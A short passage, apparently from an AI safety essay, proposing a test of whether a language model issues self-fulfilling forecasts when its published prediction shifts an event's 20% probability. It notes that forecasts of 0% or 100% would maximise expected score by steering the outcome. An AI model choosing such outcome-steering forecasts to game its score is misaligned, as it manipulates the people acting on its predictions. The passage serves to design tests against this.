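A more direct test would give a model the event with a 20% starting probability, explain how a published forecast changes that probability, and ask for a forecast to publish. An answer of 20% would leave out the forecast's effect, 50% would be the fixed point, and 0% or 100% would give the best expected score. The tester could also ask for a forecast that nobody will read before the event, for which the correct answer is 20%. This resembles Maxwell's suggested safeguard of asking for predictions on the assumption that people will ignore them. The prompt should not ask for a forecast that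 remains true after publication, because a correct answer would then show only that the model can solve the equation.
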